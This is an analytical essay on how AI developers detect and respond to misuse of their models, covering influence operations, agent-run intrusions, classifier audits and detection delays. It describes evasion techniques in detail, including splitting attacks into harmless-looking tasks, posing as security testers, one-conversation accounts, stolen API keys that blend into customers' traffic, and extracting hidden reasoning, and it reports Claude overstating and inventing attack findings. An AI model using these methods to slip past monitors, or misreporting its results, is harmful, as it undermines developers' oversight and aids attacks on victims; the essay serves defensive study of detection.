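An operation that reaches few people can still do serious harm. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale works well for operations that seek to go viral but has limits for others. The Iranian opposition network was only a Category Two, but a person in Iran who confided in the cloned activist could have been in danger even if nobody else saw the conversation.

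### Seeing an operation while it is being built

Anthropic sees propaganda early, which should give it an advantage over social media companies. It says this often lets it disrupt an operation "before it gets off the ground". The best example, from the surveillance section of its September report, is a commercial surveillance vendor that used Claude to prepare more than 255 fake social media identities. Anthropic banned the account in June 2026 and found no sign that anyone had used the identities before then.

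The nine influence operations support the argument less well. Anthropic describes material already in circulation in every one. The people working for Russian state media had spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the September 2025 election, and Anthropic's report covers only activity it disrupted from December onwards. The Malaysian operation was probably nearer its beginning, since its operators had registered their fake news site's domain in May 2026, but they already managed about 1,000 fake X accounts.

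Published cases may understate the advantage. When a developer stops an operation before it posts anything, investigators may have no public material to help them identify who ran it, and the case would be less interesting to report. Anthropic doesn't say how many operations were stopped this early.

A developer may see a plan in time and still be unable to stop it. In October 2025 the Chinese law enforcement user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon afterwards became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI then found one of the report's hashtags on X and other sites. The posts had almost no audience, but not because ChatGPT had refused to help.

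Anthropic also knew little about what happened after publication. It couldn't identify all the channels that carried the Bangladeshi videos, or say how much of the Russian outlets' output had passed through Claude. Its report is inconsistent about whether speeches that the UAE operator wrote for two people were delivered at the UN Human Rights Council. The overview says they were, but the account of the case says Anthropic cannot confirm that any of the testimony reached its intended audience.

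## Cyberattacks carried out with AI agents

Developers can see much more of a cyberattack carried out with an AI agent than of propaganda, which they often lose sight of after it is published. An *agent* is a model that runs commands on a computer, reads the results and decides what to do next, so the commands, the replies from the victim's systems and sometimes the stolen data pass through the model. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that in March 2025 attackers were still copying and pasting from chatbot conversations. By September, one group was using Claude to do most of the work of breaking into companies and government agencies.

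### Why the order of the steps matters

An agent's session may contain thousands of steps, many of them commands that system administrators use every day. Suppose two people each have an agent list the machines on a company's network, try some passwords and open a customer database. Up to this point, the two sessions may be almost identical. The company has hired the first person to test its security, and his agent then writes a list of faults for the company. The other person's agent copies the database and writes a ransom note.

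Checking every step separately also causes too many false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags a harmless step with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags an honest session of *n* steps at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a monitor judges each step separately and wrongly flags one in 1,000, an honest session of 2,000 steps has an 86% chance of a false alarm. To reduce that chance to 1%, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one step in 200,000. A monitor that reads the whole session makes one judgement instead of 2,000, and it can detect that a ransom note doesn't fit a security test, though by then the theft has already happened.

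An attacker may carry out a whole attack in one session or spread it over many sessions or accounts. This affects how many conversations an investigator has to analyse together.

### Seventeen victims and a cover story

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude helped to find targets, break into networks and sort the stolen files. It also used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

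The criminal kept a file of instructions for Claude to read in every session. The file described the work as security testing under official support contracts. This could explain the break-ins but not the ransom notes, so a single session containing both was enough to expose the crime. Counting the victims required combining sessions, and the shared instruction file would have made those sessions easy to match. Anthropic banned more than one account but doesn't say how many there were or how it first found them.

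### Thirty targets and many small jobs

The attacker in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) divided the work much more carefully. Anthropic has "high confidence" that the attacker was a Chinese state-sponsored group. It targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions, although CyberScoop reported at least 30 breaches.

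The human operators chose the targets, and a program they had built split each attack into small technical tasks for several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The program kept track of the attack and collected the results from many sessions. The operators also posed as employees of security firms running defensive tests.

Recognising this attack therefore required analysis across sessions. According to Anthropic, the role-play hid the operators long enough to launch the campaign, but "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. This suggests that some signal built up over many requests, such as their volume or a series of weak warnings. Anthropic doesn't say whether the detection drew on several accounts or only one. It spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banned further accounts as it identified them. Comparing accounts probably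 helped with the mapping, but there is no evidence that it led to the discovery.

Some individual sessions may have revealed more than the attackers intended. According to the report, Claude carried out its tasks without seeing the malicious context, but it also kept detailed notes on stolen passwords and the progress of the attack so that one operator could hand over to another. A reviewer who found those notes would have had little need to read the other sessions.

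### One conversation per account

An attacker can go further and use a new account for each piece of work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking operator who did this while developing malware for Windows. OpenAI called the operation ScopeCreep because the operator hid the malware in a fake copy of a tool that draws crosshairs for video gamers. The operator signed up with a temporary email address, held one conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned the account and opened another. ChatGPT was giving advice, not acting as an agent, but someone directing an agent could divide the work the same way.

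Each account had only one session, so combining sessions by account would have achieved nothing. A few conversations were suspicious by themselves, such as a request for help getting antivirus software to ignore certain files. Others could have come from any programmer, including one about a web request that kept failing. Linking these to the malware required analysis across accounts. The operator often had to paste in code to get help with it, so the conversations probably shared recognisable pieces of the same program.

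OpenAI credits the discovery to its "scaled cyber abuse detection process". This could mean a classifier that reads each conversation, a comparison between accounts, or both. The company that hosted the fake tool took it down, and OpenAI found no sign that the malware had spread widely.

### Spies, students and thieves in 2026

Anthropic doesn't say what first alerted it to the cyberattacks in its September 2026 report. The descriptions show only how much information an investigator would have had to combine to understand each operation.

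A Russian espionage group that Anthropic connects with Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state, used AI agents to prepare deceptive emails, break into accounts and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product recognised the group's malware, agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it. The group's targets included ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's count includes some that may appear only in the group's plans.

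A single session of such rewriting would have been a strong sign of abuse, although some hired testers do similar work. Recognising espionage required comparing the targets across sessions. An ordinary thief might steal from a drone manufacturer, but the war was the main connection between that manufacturer, a military education institute and two former Ukrainian officials.

A group of Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations. Their agents saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions so that each session could continue from the last. As a result, one session can contain the history of the whole campaign. The group from the November 2025 report used its own program to track the attack, so a reviewer could learn less from any one session. An attacker who wants Claude to plan intelligently has to tell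 it more, which leaves more evidence for the developer to find.

The third operation involved several suspected affiliates of the extortion gang ShinyHunters. One downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access codes that programmers had left inside. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. That affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. According to Anthropic, AI agents did nearly all of this work.

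Each theft could be recognised within the session where it happened, but connecting the thieves required analysis across accounts. The affiliates had their own tools and routines, but Anthropic concluded from their methods and aims that they belonged to one operation. That evidence is rather weak unless Anthropic has more that it didn't publish. The same report describes unrelated attackers who use publicly available frameworks such as PentAGI, which provide much of the software needed to run an attack through agents. As more attackers download the same framework, it becomes harder to tell from their methods who they are.

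### Attacks on somebody else's key

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist, or politically motivated hacker, used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations. Claude also helped build a search engine where visitors could search by name for people associated with a political movement. The search engine combined material from these break-ins with tens of millions of records from older leaks.

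The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen *API keys*, secret codes that customers' programs send with each request so the developer knows whom to bill. The hacktivist found keys that customers had accidentally left in public software packages, and rotated between the keys. Anthropic says this blended the attack's traffic with that of the keys' owners.

Suppose a travel company's booking assistant sends Claude 50,000 requests a day, and an intruder sends another 500 with the company's stolen key. The account's traffic grows by 1%, which nobody would notice on a busy day. If the intruder spreads the 500 requests over ten customers of this size, each account's traffic grows by 0.1%. The accounts also look trustworthy, because real companies opened them and pay for them. Investigators can often connect the accounts in a pool through shared payment cards or sign-up details, but the only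 link between these ten companies is that their keys were stolen.

Account-based analysis fails here because each account mixes the work of two unrelated users and contains only about a tenth of the attack. A summary of the travel company's account would mostly describe hotel bookings. A detector like Magnet, which adds up the components of an attack under one user ID, might never collect enough of them to raise a flag, and any flag it did raise would identify the travel company as the attacker.

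An investigator therefore has to separate the intruder's requests from the owner's, then link them across accounts. Network addresses help if the intruder connects through a server that the owner never uses, and Anthropic published such addresses for the hacktivist. The content can help too, since requests to break into a newspaper stand out from a booking assistant's usual requests. But this contrast disappears if the key belongs to a security company, or to a business that passes thousands of strangers' requests to Claude.

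This kind of attack is also harder to stop than misuse from an ordinary account, because banning the account would cut off the victim. The developer can cancel the stolen key and leave the account open, but an attacker who has more keys moves to the next one.

Other attackers in the report also used stolen AI keys. When ShinyHunters affiliates found AI keys during a break-in, they switched their attacks to them and used one key for about three weeks. A Russian-speaking criminal automated the switch after stealing keys from an AI vendor, then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says all the keys came from customers' systems, not its own. Besides hiding the attacker, a stolen key can be resold, and its rightful owner pays for the computing.

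### What 832 banned accounts can show

Finding out what most attackers use AI for requires looking at many cases together. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) looked for patterns in 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigations had both helped find these accounts. The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. ATT&CK groups *techniques* under broader *tactics*, such as gaining access or stealing data. The study recorded 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

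The most common use was preparing tools for an attack. The study found that 560 accounts, or 67.3%, had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, had used it for *lateral movement*, which means moving between computers inside a network the attacker has already entered. About 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, so most of these people were working with an agent, even if many only wanted it to write programs.

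Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of separate scores for the threat the person posed, Claude's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so one zero makes the whole score zero, and someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would count as harmless. Adding the scores avoids this, but the total measures how worrying an account is, not how likely an attack is to succeed.

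The scores support the idea that the way steps fit together reveals more than a list of them. The espionage group from the November 2025 report received the maximum score of 100 but used only about as many techniques (30) as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because Claude carried out long chains of these techniques without help. Across the whole sample, the correlation between risk and the number of techniques was only 0.27, so technique count explains about 7% of the variation in risk. The count also differed little by skill. In Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20.

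The study's main limit is that it includes only people whom Anthropic caught. Suppose 1,000 accounts misuse Claude for hacking and half of them write malware. If Anthropic catches 60% of the malware writers but only 30% of the others, it bans 300 malware writers and 150 others. Two-thirds of the banned accounts then wrote malware, although only half of all the abusive accounts did. The study's figure of 67.3% could be too high for this reason, or too low if malware writers are unusually good at hiding.

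The sample is even narrower because Guru and colleagues kept only accounts with enough detail to identify techniques. Accounts like those in the ScopeCreep case, each used for one conversation about one programming problem, would rarely qualify. The study also treats each account as a separate actor, so a criminal with 20 banned accounts could count as 20 actors. It has no comparison group of honest security testers, who use many of the same techniques, so it can't show how well any of these patterns would separate attackers from legitimate customers.

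The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They think attackers' habits changed too, because more of them used Claude for work inside networks they had already entered. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a commentary by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that capable attackers may avoid Anthropic's monitoring by using open-source models or other companies' models, and concludes that the data probably understates what the best attackers are doing.

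### Doubts about the November 2025 report

Many security specialists were unimpressed by Anthropic's account of the Chinese espionage campaign. They most often complained that it contained no *indicators of compromise*, which are traces such as network addresses, web domains and file fingerprints. Other organisations can search their records for these to check whether the same attacker has targeted them. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont made this criticism, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, a specialist known as djnn objects that little in the report was verifiable. The news site BleepingComputer asked for technical information and received no answer, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. SC Media noted that Anthropic hadn't explained how it attributed the campaign to China, and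 that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed it.

Others suspected Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of scaring people so that regulators would drive open-source models out of existence. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject, but that doesn't show that the company invented or exaggerated the attack.

Critics also dispute how much Claude did by itself. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers could get models "to jump through hoops that nobody else can". Anthropic says the attackers did it by splitting up the work and lying about its purpose. Later experiments by Isak and Dressman make this more plausible, since splitting a harmful task across sessions doubled the success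 rate. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* summarises a broader objection, that agents could not yet complete tasks of many steps without human input. Agents now do this routinely, which greatly weakens the objection but doesn't prove what happened in September 2025.

Anthropic helped the sceptics' case by publishing some careless numbers. It originally announced that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The next day, it corrected this to thousands of requests in total at the peak, "often multiple per second". Anthropic also says that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, but doesn't define what it counted. In one example from the full report, Claude works for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, which would put Claude's share of the time at about 96%. Anthropic does admit in the report that Claude often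 overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic has since partly answered its critics by publishing many indicators that defenders can use. The lists in its September 2026 report include network addresses, domains and malware names, but they all concern the 2026 cases, so they don't help anyone check the 2025 campaign.

MITRE has since added that campaign to ATT&CK, with a more detailed public description that includes the list of techniques djnn had found missing from the original report. But the entries in MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)* cite Anthropic's report as their source, so they organise its claims without confirming them.

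The Russian case has better outside evidence, because researchers outside Anthropic described much the same operation as Anthropic did from its own records. Anthropic says the group compromised companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach particular guests, and notes that Microsoft described the same method in July 2026. Anomali (2026), a digest from a security company, reports that researchers attributed such a campaign to a subgroup of Midnight Blizzard.

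The records of the Claude sessions could show whether a person or a model chose each command in the 2025 campaign, but Anthropic has not published them. Even a full list of indicators would not have settled the argument about autonomy, because a network address in a victim's records can show that an attacker was there but not who or what chose the next command.

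## Turning a discovery into a better safeguard

At the end of an investigation, a developer bans the accounts it has linked to the operation. This stops the misuse for the moment but leaves the weakness in place, so the operator can return with new accounts and others can copy the method. Preventing this requires further changes, and most of those described in the published cases are quite narrow.

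### What a developer can change

A new classifier is the broadest of the usual fixes because it can catch people unconnected with the original operation. After the extortion campaign against 17 organisations, Anthropic set out to build one for that type of attack. Anthropic wrote in its full August 2025 report that it had begun developing the classifier, but wrote in the accompanying announcement that it had developed one, so it isn't clear whether the classifier was already in use. A classifier can do little, however, about requests that are harmless in themselves, such as those from the 2024 spam network.

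A detector for a behavioural signature looks for something narrower, the habits of one operator. Anthropic built such detectors after five of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report. It doesn't publish what they look for, but the Bangladeshi operator's batches of 15 headlines and three stories would make an obvious signature. A detector could recognise that format in the first request from a new account and would rarely flag anyone else, but it would fail as soon as he asked for 12 headlines and four stories. A looser detector that looked for any bulk request for Bengali political news would still catch him, but it would also flag real newsrooms.

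Developers can also look for the servers and web domains that a known group uses. In October 2024, a North Korean group that infects programmers' computers through fake job interviews opened four Claude accounts from infrastructure that security researchers had linked to it. Anthropic's automated checks banned two of the accounts before they sent any prompts, and the group abandoned the others. This is the clearest published example of automated detection keeping a known group out, although the group's campaign continued and has since had more than 140 victims.

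Identity checks make new accounts harder to open, especially for someone who needs thousands. According to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026), Anthropic had begun asking some users for government-issued documents by April 2026. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists preventing abuse among the purposes of these checks. But criminals have already got past similar checks elsewhere. The Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies had bots that got through automated identity checks on exchanges and marketplaces. He also sent victims to a copy of a verification site that passed their details to the real one, then took over the session once they had completed the genuine check. Someone with a stolen API key avoids the check altogether, because the key's rightful owner has already opened the account.

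Changing the model or how it delivers answers can stop operators who haven't been detected yet. To make copied conversations less useful for training other models, Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full. It also returns a coded reference to the full version for later turns of the conversation. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had saved these references, opened new sessions and induced Claude to turn them back into the original reasoning. Anthropic says it is introducing new defences against this. Changes of this kind also prevent honest customers from seeing the full reasoning.

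Attackers can test a changed model as thoroughly as its developer does. One AI company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting its reasoning. Most of the techniques failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. An attacker needs only one technique that works, and a safeguard that defeated 99.9% of 12,000 techniques would still leave 12.

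None of these changes protects other companies' models. For that, the developer has to warn those companies, as OpenAI did in the Kenyan case, and they have to act on the warning.

In its August 2025 report, Anthropic credits Clio with the discovery of a Russian-speaking malware developer. This is one of the few later cases it attributes to the tool, and its description of the case doesn't mention any change to its safeguards. Clio has contributed more visibly by showing where existing classifiers go wrong.

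### The 2024 classifier audit

Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to compare Anthropic's classifiers with ratings from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took a random sample of conversations from Claude's website and apps and had the model rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5. For each cluster, they then compared the average rating with the share of conversations the classifiers had flagged.

The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no linear relationship. Squaring 0.71 gives about 0.5, so each measure accounts for roughly half the variation in the other. Tamkin and colleagues were mainly interested in where the measures disagreed. They took a cluster with high concern scores and few flags as a sign that the classifiers were missing something, and one with low scores and many flags as a sign of false alarms.

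The false alarms included requests for help with CVs and job applications. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the classifiers misclassified these as attempts to track or target someone, perhaps because they contain so many personal details. The classifiers also flagged harmless programming questions about security and networks, and conversations about choosing a profile picture. They flagged conversations about the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons too, apparently because players' lists of weapons, spells and damage points looked like plans for violence.

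In the other direction, the classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules forbade in any language. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence, but only 31% in the one about unconstrained role-play. Users whose conversations weren't flagged didn't necessarily get what they wanted, since Claude may have refused. Anthropic also had other classifiers that weren't part of the comparison.

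The audit's main weakness is that it assumes Sonnet's scores are correct. Tamkin and colleagues had found them reliable in separate tests, but Sonnet could still be too suspicious of dark fiction. The 31% is also the share of conversations flagged, not the share of violations caught. If the role-play cluster had 100 conversations, 40 of which broke the rules, and the classifiers flagged 31 of those 40, they would have caught more than three-quarters of the violations. The average can also hide mistakes, because it would still be 31% if the classifiers had flagged the wrong 31 conversations.

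The audit couldn't reveal mistakes that Sonnet and the classifiers shared. The spam network's keyword requests would have received low concern scores and few flags, so the two methods would have seemed to agree correctly that nothing was wrong with their cluster. The audit was useful for finding errors about content, but it could detect almost no coordinated misuse. To find shared mistakes, people would have to check a random sample of conversations, including ones on which Sonnet and the classifiers agree.

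Tamkin and colleagues say such findings can help improve classifiers, but they give no figures for how the classifiers performed after any correction. Readers therefore can't tell whether the classifiers still wrongly flag Dungeons & Dragons players.

By 2026, Anthropic was routinely giving its safeguards team aggregated data on violations found in research runs. In the pilot, it let outside researchers see most categories of violation but altered or removed those that described how users had got around its safeguards. Those categories are probably the most useful to the people who repair the safeguards.

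### The biology platform that came back

A safeguard can work as intended without stopping the operation. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a grant application that proposed making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Chikungunya spreads through mosquitoes and can cause severe pain for months. Such research can help with vaccines, and Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm. But the application described the work as civilian while placing it at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated even though its classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the request.

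The platform behind the request served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. It sent their traffic through American servers and used a service with *zero data retention*, which means the conversations are not kept. But the developers did some of their own work outside this arrangement, through resellers and false accounts, and in those conversations they discussed customers who were annoyed by Claude's refusals. They had already built a fallback that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model.

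Anthropic banned all the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, he was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities, and his customers could still reach Claude through partners with zero data retention.

He then changed the platform so that biology questions went to more permissive models. Before releasing the new version, he tested it with requests that Claude normally rejects, and the test failed if any of them reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this, because he had described it as a way to reduce excessive refusals. Claude also edited papers and other material from the chikungunya project, which now described the changes to the virus as losses of function. Anthropic concluded from this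 material that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal.

The classifier seems to have remained effective throughout, since the operator took care to keep forbidden requests away from Claude. The ban delayed him by a few days. Anthropic doesn't say whether the other companies acted on its warning, but he evidently still expected to find a model that would answer those requests.

Alibaba also returned quickly after a ban, using its second pool of accounts. OpenAI disrupted a Russian influence operation called Stop News in October 2024, and OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes its return. The operators still wrote for websites posing as the same news outlets in Africa and Britain, but they now made few images with ChatGPT. Instead, they asked it for video scripts and for prompts that they apparently gave to other companies' video models.

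VIGINUM, a French government agency that tracks foreign interference, observed that the operation's use of AI-generated images had fallen sharply since Meta and OpenAI published their reports on it. If the operators were reacting to those reports, publishing them had helped other investigators but had also shown the operators which habit to drop. A detector that relied on the operation's images would have become much less useful, while one that relied on its website names would still have worked.

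### Accounts and capabilities

A ban ends an operator's access to a model, but he can still use what he has already obtained from it. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance platform designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The platform runs on the service's own computers with local AI models. Anthropic acknowledges that banning the consultant interrupted his design work but not the use of the platform. A group in Yemen that used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets had also already built simulation tools that work offline.

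Operators who need a model every day lose more from a ban, at least until they find another model. The fake profiles on the dating apps, for example, stop sending messages when their operators lose access to Claude. But OpenAI reported in October 2025 that the groups it banned were increasingly using several models, which makes a lost model easier to replace.

Safeguards can still limit an operator by forcing him to use a worse model. In 2026, Zhipu tried to collect answers about hacking from Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. Fable's safeguards spoiled so many attempts that Zhipu switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees chose these models because they thought the safeguards on them were weaker. A researcher working on bird flu likewise ended up using only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which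 are among Anthropic's weakest models and gave him mostly clerical help.

Moves like these are better evidence that a safeguard works than a ban is, because they show that an operator has given up trying to get past it. They also show the developer which of its models to protect next.

### How to tell whether a fix worked

Anthropic usually ends its case descriptions by saying it has improved its detection, but doesn't give a measurement. One measure is how many banned operators return, but a developer can count only the returns it notices. Suppose 60 of 100 banned operators come back and the developer recognises 30 of them. If a better detector then recognises 54 of the 60, the measured return rate rises from 30% to 54%, although the safeguard has improved. If the operators instead learn to hide, the measured rate falls and the safeguard appears to be working.

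Deciding what counts as a return is also difficult. In June 2026, OpenAI exposed a Chinese tariff campaign. An X account in the campaign had posted images of the Philippine president that an earlier operation had also used, but OpenAI judged this insufficient to prove a connection. The return rate would be higher if the campaign were counted as a return than if it were counted as a new operation.

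Small numbers add to the uncertainty. If none of the five influence operators for whom Anthropic built signature detectors ever came back, that would sound impressive. But if each operator independently had a 45% chance of returning, all five would stay away about one time in 20:

(1 − 0.45)⁵ ≈ 0.05

A more useful measure is how much a returning operator achieves before the next ban. The two North Korean accounts that Anthropic banned immediately achieved nothing. A developer could learn about returns it has missed by using tips from other companies or searching public websites for its model's output. It could also have staff imitate a banned operator who has changed habits and see how long it takes to detect them.

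Developers can also test a new safeguard on *held-out cases*, which are cases not used to build it. They have to hold out whole operations. If engineers built a detector from 20 of the Bangladeshi operator's 29 accounts and tested it on the other nine, it would probably catch them all, because the same program wrote the requests. This would show only that the detector recognises that program. A fake-news classifier should be tested on an operation its builders have never seen, and a signature detector on the same operator's later activity. For example, OpenAI could build a signature detector from what Stop News did in 2024 and run it on the accounts from 2025.

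The old safeguard should be given the same test as the new one, with both set to produce the same number of false alarms on ordinary traffic. If the old one catches 12 of 20 held-out operations and the new one catches 17, the new one is an improvement, provided it doesn't catch more by flagging a whole group of legitimate users, such as marketing agencies in Nairobi. Anthropic could check its 2024 classifiers in a similar way, by repeating the audit on new conversations with human reviewers in place of Sonnet.

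## How quickly the feedback arrives

No developer has published how long it usually takes to discover coordinated misuse and change a safeguard in response. Some published cases include enough dates to estimate parts of that time, and a simple model of sampling offers a possible explanation for the rest.

### From the first request to a changed safeguard

Feedback time has six stages. An operation produces enough activity to stand out, somebody runs an analysis that covers it, and a person notices the result, which ends the detection delay. Investigators then work out which accounts belong to the operation, the developer bans them, and engineers change the safeguard. Publication comes last but isn't part of feedback time, because a developer can repair a safeguard without telling the public.

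The stages can overlap. In the Chinese espionage case, Anthropic banned accounts during its ten-day investigation. It also used Claude extensively to analyse the data, which probably shortened the investigation.

It can be hard to decide when to start measuring detection delay. Anthropic reports that the Russian group that wrote software for a drone swarm opened its accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 but began the project in mid-May 2026. Eight of its nine accounts did only ordinary freelance work. The delay in this case should count from mid-May, because there was no weapons project to detect before then. An operation may also have begun on another company's model, so one developer's dates may miss the start. OpenAI observes that operators may use different models at different points in their work.

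### The dates in the published cases

The table lists cases with at least one date or duration relevant to delay. A dash means the developer hasn't published the date.

| Case | First known activity | Recognised | Banned | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-engine spam network | earlier in 2024 | late September 2024 | — | December 2024 |
| North Korean job-interview group | 22 October 2024 | at once | at once (two of four accounts) | 27 August 2025 |
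| Ransomware seller in Britain | on sale by 17 January 2025 | — | — | 27 August 2025 |
| Chinese campaign against Vietnam | undated, lasted nine months | — | — | 27 August 2025 |
| Extortion of 17 organisations | — | June 2025 | — | 27 August 2025 |
| Chinese espionage campaign | — | mid-September 2025 | over the next ten days | 13 November 2025 |
| French agency's fake newsrooms | June–July 2025 (most fake accounts) | 11 September 2025 | December 2025 or later | September 2026 |
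| People working for Russian state media | before 28 September 2025 | — | December 2025 or later | September 2026 |
| Chinese campaign against Takaichi | October 2025 | — | — | 25 February 2026 |
| Alibaba's account pools | 22 April 2026 | by 10 June 2026 | — | June 2026 |
| French-speaking hacktivist | spring 2026, lasted a month | — | — | September 2026 |
| ShinyHunters' stolen AI key | undated, used for three weeks | — | — | September 2026 |
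| Platform for virus researchers | — | May 2026 | May 2026 | September 2026 |
| Bird flu researcher | undated, lasted several weeks | May 2026 | — | September 2026 |
| Malaysian election platform | 10 May 2026 (news site's domain) | — | by end of August 2026 | September 2026 |
| Russian drone-swarm group | mid-May 2026 | — | by end of August 2026 | September 2026 |
| Vendor with 255 fake identities | — | — | June 2026 | September 2026 |

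Only four rows date both the first activity and its recognition, even roughly, and only the North Korean row gives exact dates. Part of the delay in recognising the spam network may have been unavoidable. Clio, the tool that exposed it, had been in development for only about six months when Platformer described it in December 2024, so it didn't exist yet if the spammers began in January.

In the French agency's case, the fake accounts were six to fifteen weeks old on 11 September 2025. Their age is only a rough guide to the detection delay, because the agency may have started using Claude before or after it opened those accounts, and 11 September may be the date of the telltale articles rather than of their discovery. The ban came at least eleven weeks after that date, since Anthropic's report covers only operations it disrupted from December onwards. The espionage investigation took ten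 days. Anthropic may have treated that case as more urgent, or it may have found the French agency's Claude account late.

Anthropic recognised Alibaba's campaign within seven weeks, counting from the start of the period covered by its letter to two US senators, but the campaign continued afterwards. The letter counted 28.8 million exchanges up to 5 June, and Anthropic later counted more than 151 million between May and July. If both totals are complete for their periods, at least 122 million exchanges, about four-fifths of the later total, took place after 5 June. However, the later total may include traffic from before 5 June that Anthropic had not yet traced to Alibaba when it wrote the letter.

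A campaign's duration isn't necessarily the time it took to detect. The hacktivist used stolen keys for a month and the ShinyHunters affiliates used them for three weeks, but they may have stopped because Anthropic caught them, because the owners cancelled the keys, or because they had what they wanted. The Vietnam campaign lasted nine months, but Anthropic may have been watching for part of that time, since it added monitoring and shared intelligence with the authorities after analysing the campaign but doesn't mention a ban.

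Anthropic found the Vietnam campaign through what it calls "ad hoc threat hunting", in which analysts look for misuse without a fixed routine. It says it found the "first case" in its August 2025 report, presumably the extortion campaign, the same way. How soon analysts find misuse this way depends on when they decide to look.

The table's shortest delay was for the North Korean group, because Google and the security company Silent Push had already done the slow work of finding and reporting its network addresses and domains. Analysing conversations did not shorten the delay.

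### The missing last stage

None of these cases has a public date for when a safeguard changed, so nobody outside the companies can calculate the full feedback time. The extortion case allows a rough lower estimate. Anthropic dates its findings to June 2025, and if the classifier it set out to build was still unfinished when it published its full report on 27 August, the repair had already taken at least eight weeks.

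The best evidence of a completed repair is Platformer's report that the Clio team passed false alarms about Dungeons & Dragons to Anthropic's trust and safety team, which then refined its classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues drew the sample for their classifier audit from conversations held between 31 October and 13 November 2024. If that audit exposed the problem, the repair came less than two months after the earliest conversation in the sample, since Platformer reported it in December. An earlier run may have found the problem first, in which case the repair took longer.

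This was an easier problem than coordinated misuse. Any reviewer can see that a list of a paladin's weapons is harmless, and nobody has to work out who controls the accounts. Dungeons & Dragons players also don't change their behaviour to get around the fix.

### Publication delay

You can tell very little from a report's date about how quickly the developer noticed the misuse. The North Korean accounts were detected immediately, but the public learned about them ten months later. The espionage case became public about two months after Anthropic detected it, and the extortion case after two to three months. The French network became public almost a year after 11 September.

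Much of this wait comes from how developers publish. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers nine months of disruptions, so a case that closed in December went unpublished for much longer than one that closed in August. Investigators may also hold back details while they warn victims or while police are working on a case.

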